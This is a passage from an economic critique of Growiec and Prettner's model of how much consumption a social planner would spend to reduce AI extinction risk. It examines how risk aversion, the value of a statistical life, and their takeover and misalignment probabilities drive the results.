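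The extreme sensitivity to risk aversion (θ) that Growiec and Prettner report comes mostly from the value set on being alive. In their calibration, raising θ from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of almost 100,000, but it also makes a year of life about 4,400 times as valuable. If the VSL stays at $10 million, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of only 6.5.

The more people value being alive, the more they are willing to pay for safety and the less risk they are willing to take for growth. Someone who thinks a $10 million VSL is too low for extinction therefore has reason to support both a larger safety budget and a slower approach to AI. A higher value of life raises the budget moderately if utility is logarithmic, and it can drastically lower the acceptable risk if θ is above 1.

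### Very low risks

Growiec and Prettner also claim that their planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate, which they give as below 0.01%. They illustrate how to reach 0.01% using their own component probabilities, not LeCun's: a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 1% chance that it then takes over, and after that a 1% chance of misalignment and a 1% chance that it can't be corrected.

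But the planner starts paying only after a takeover has happened, and the payment of at least 10% is to remove the remaining risk of about 2%, which is 200 times LeCun's 0.01%. At 5% growth and a 5% discount rate, that payment is 12% of consumption in their calibration and 6% with a VSL of $10 million. For an immediate risk of 0.01%, their formula gives only about 0.1% of consumption a year, which a VSL of $10 million would roughly halve.
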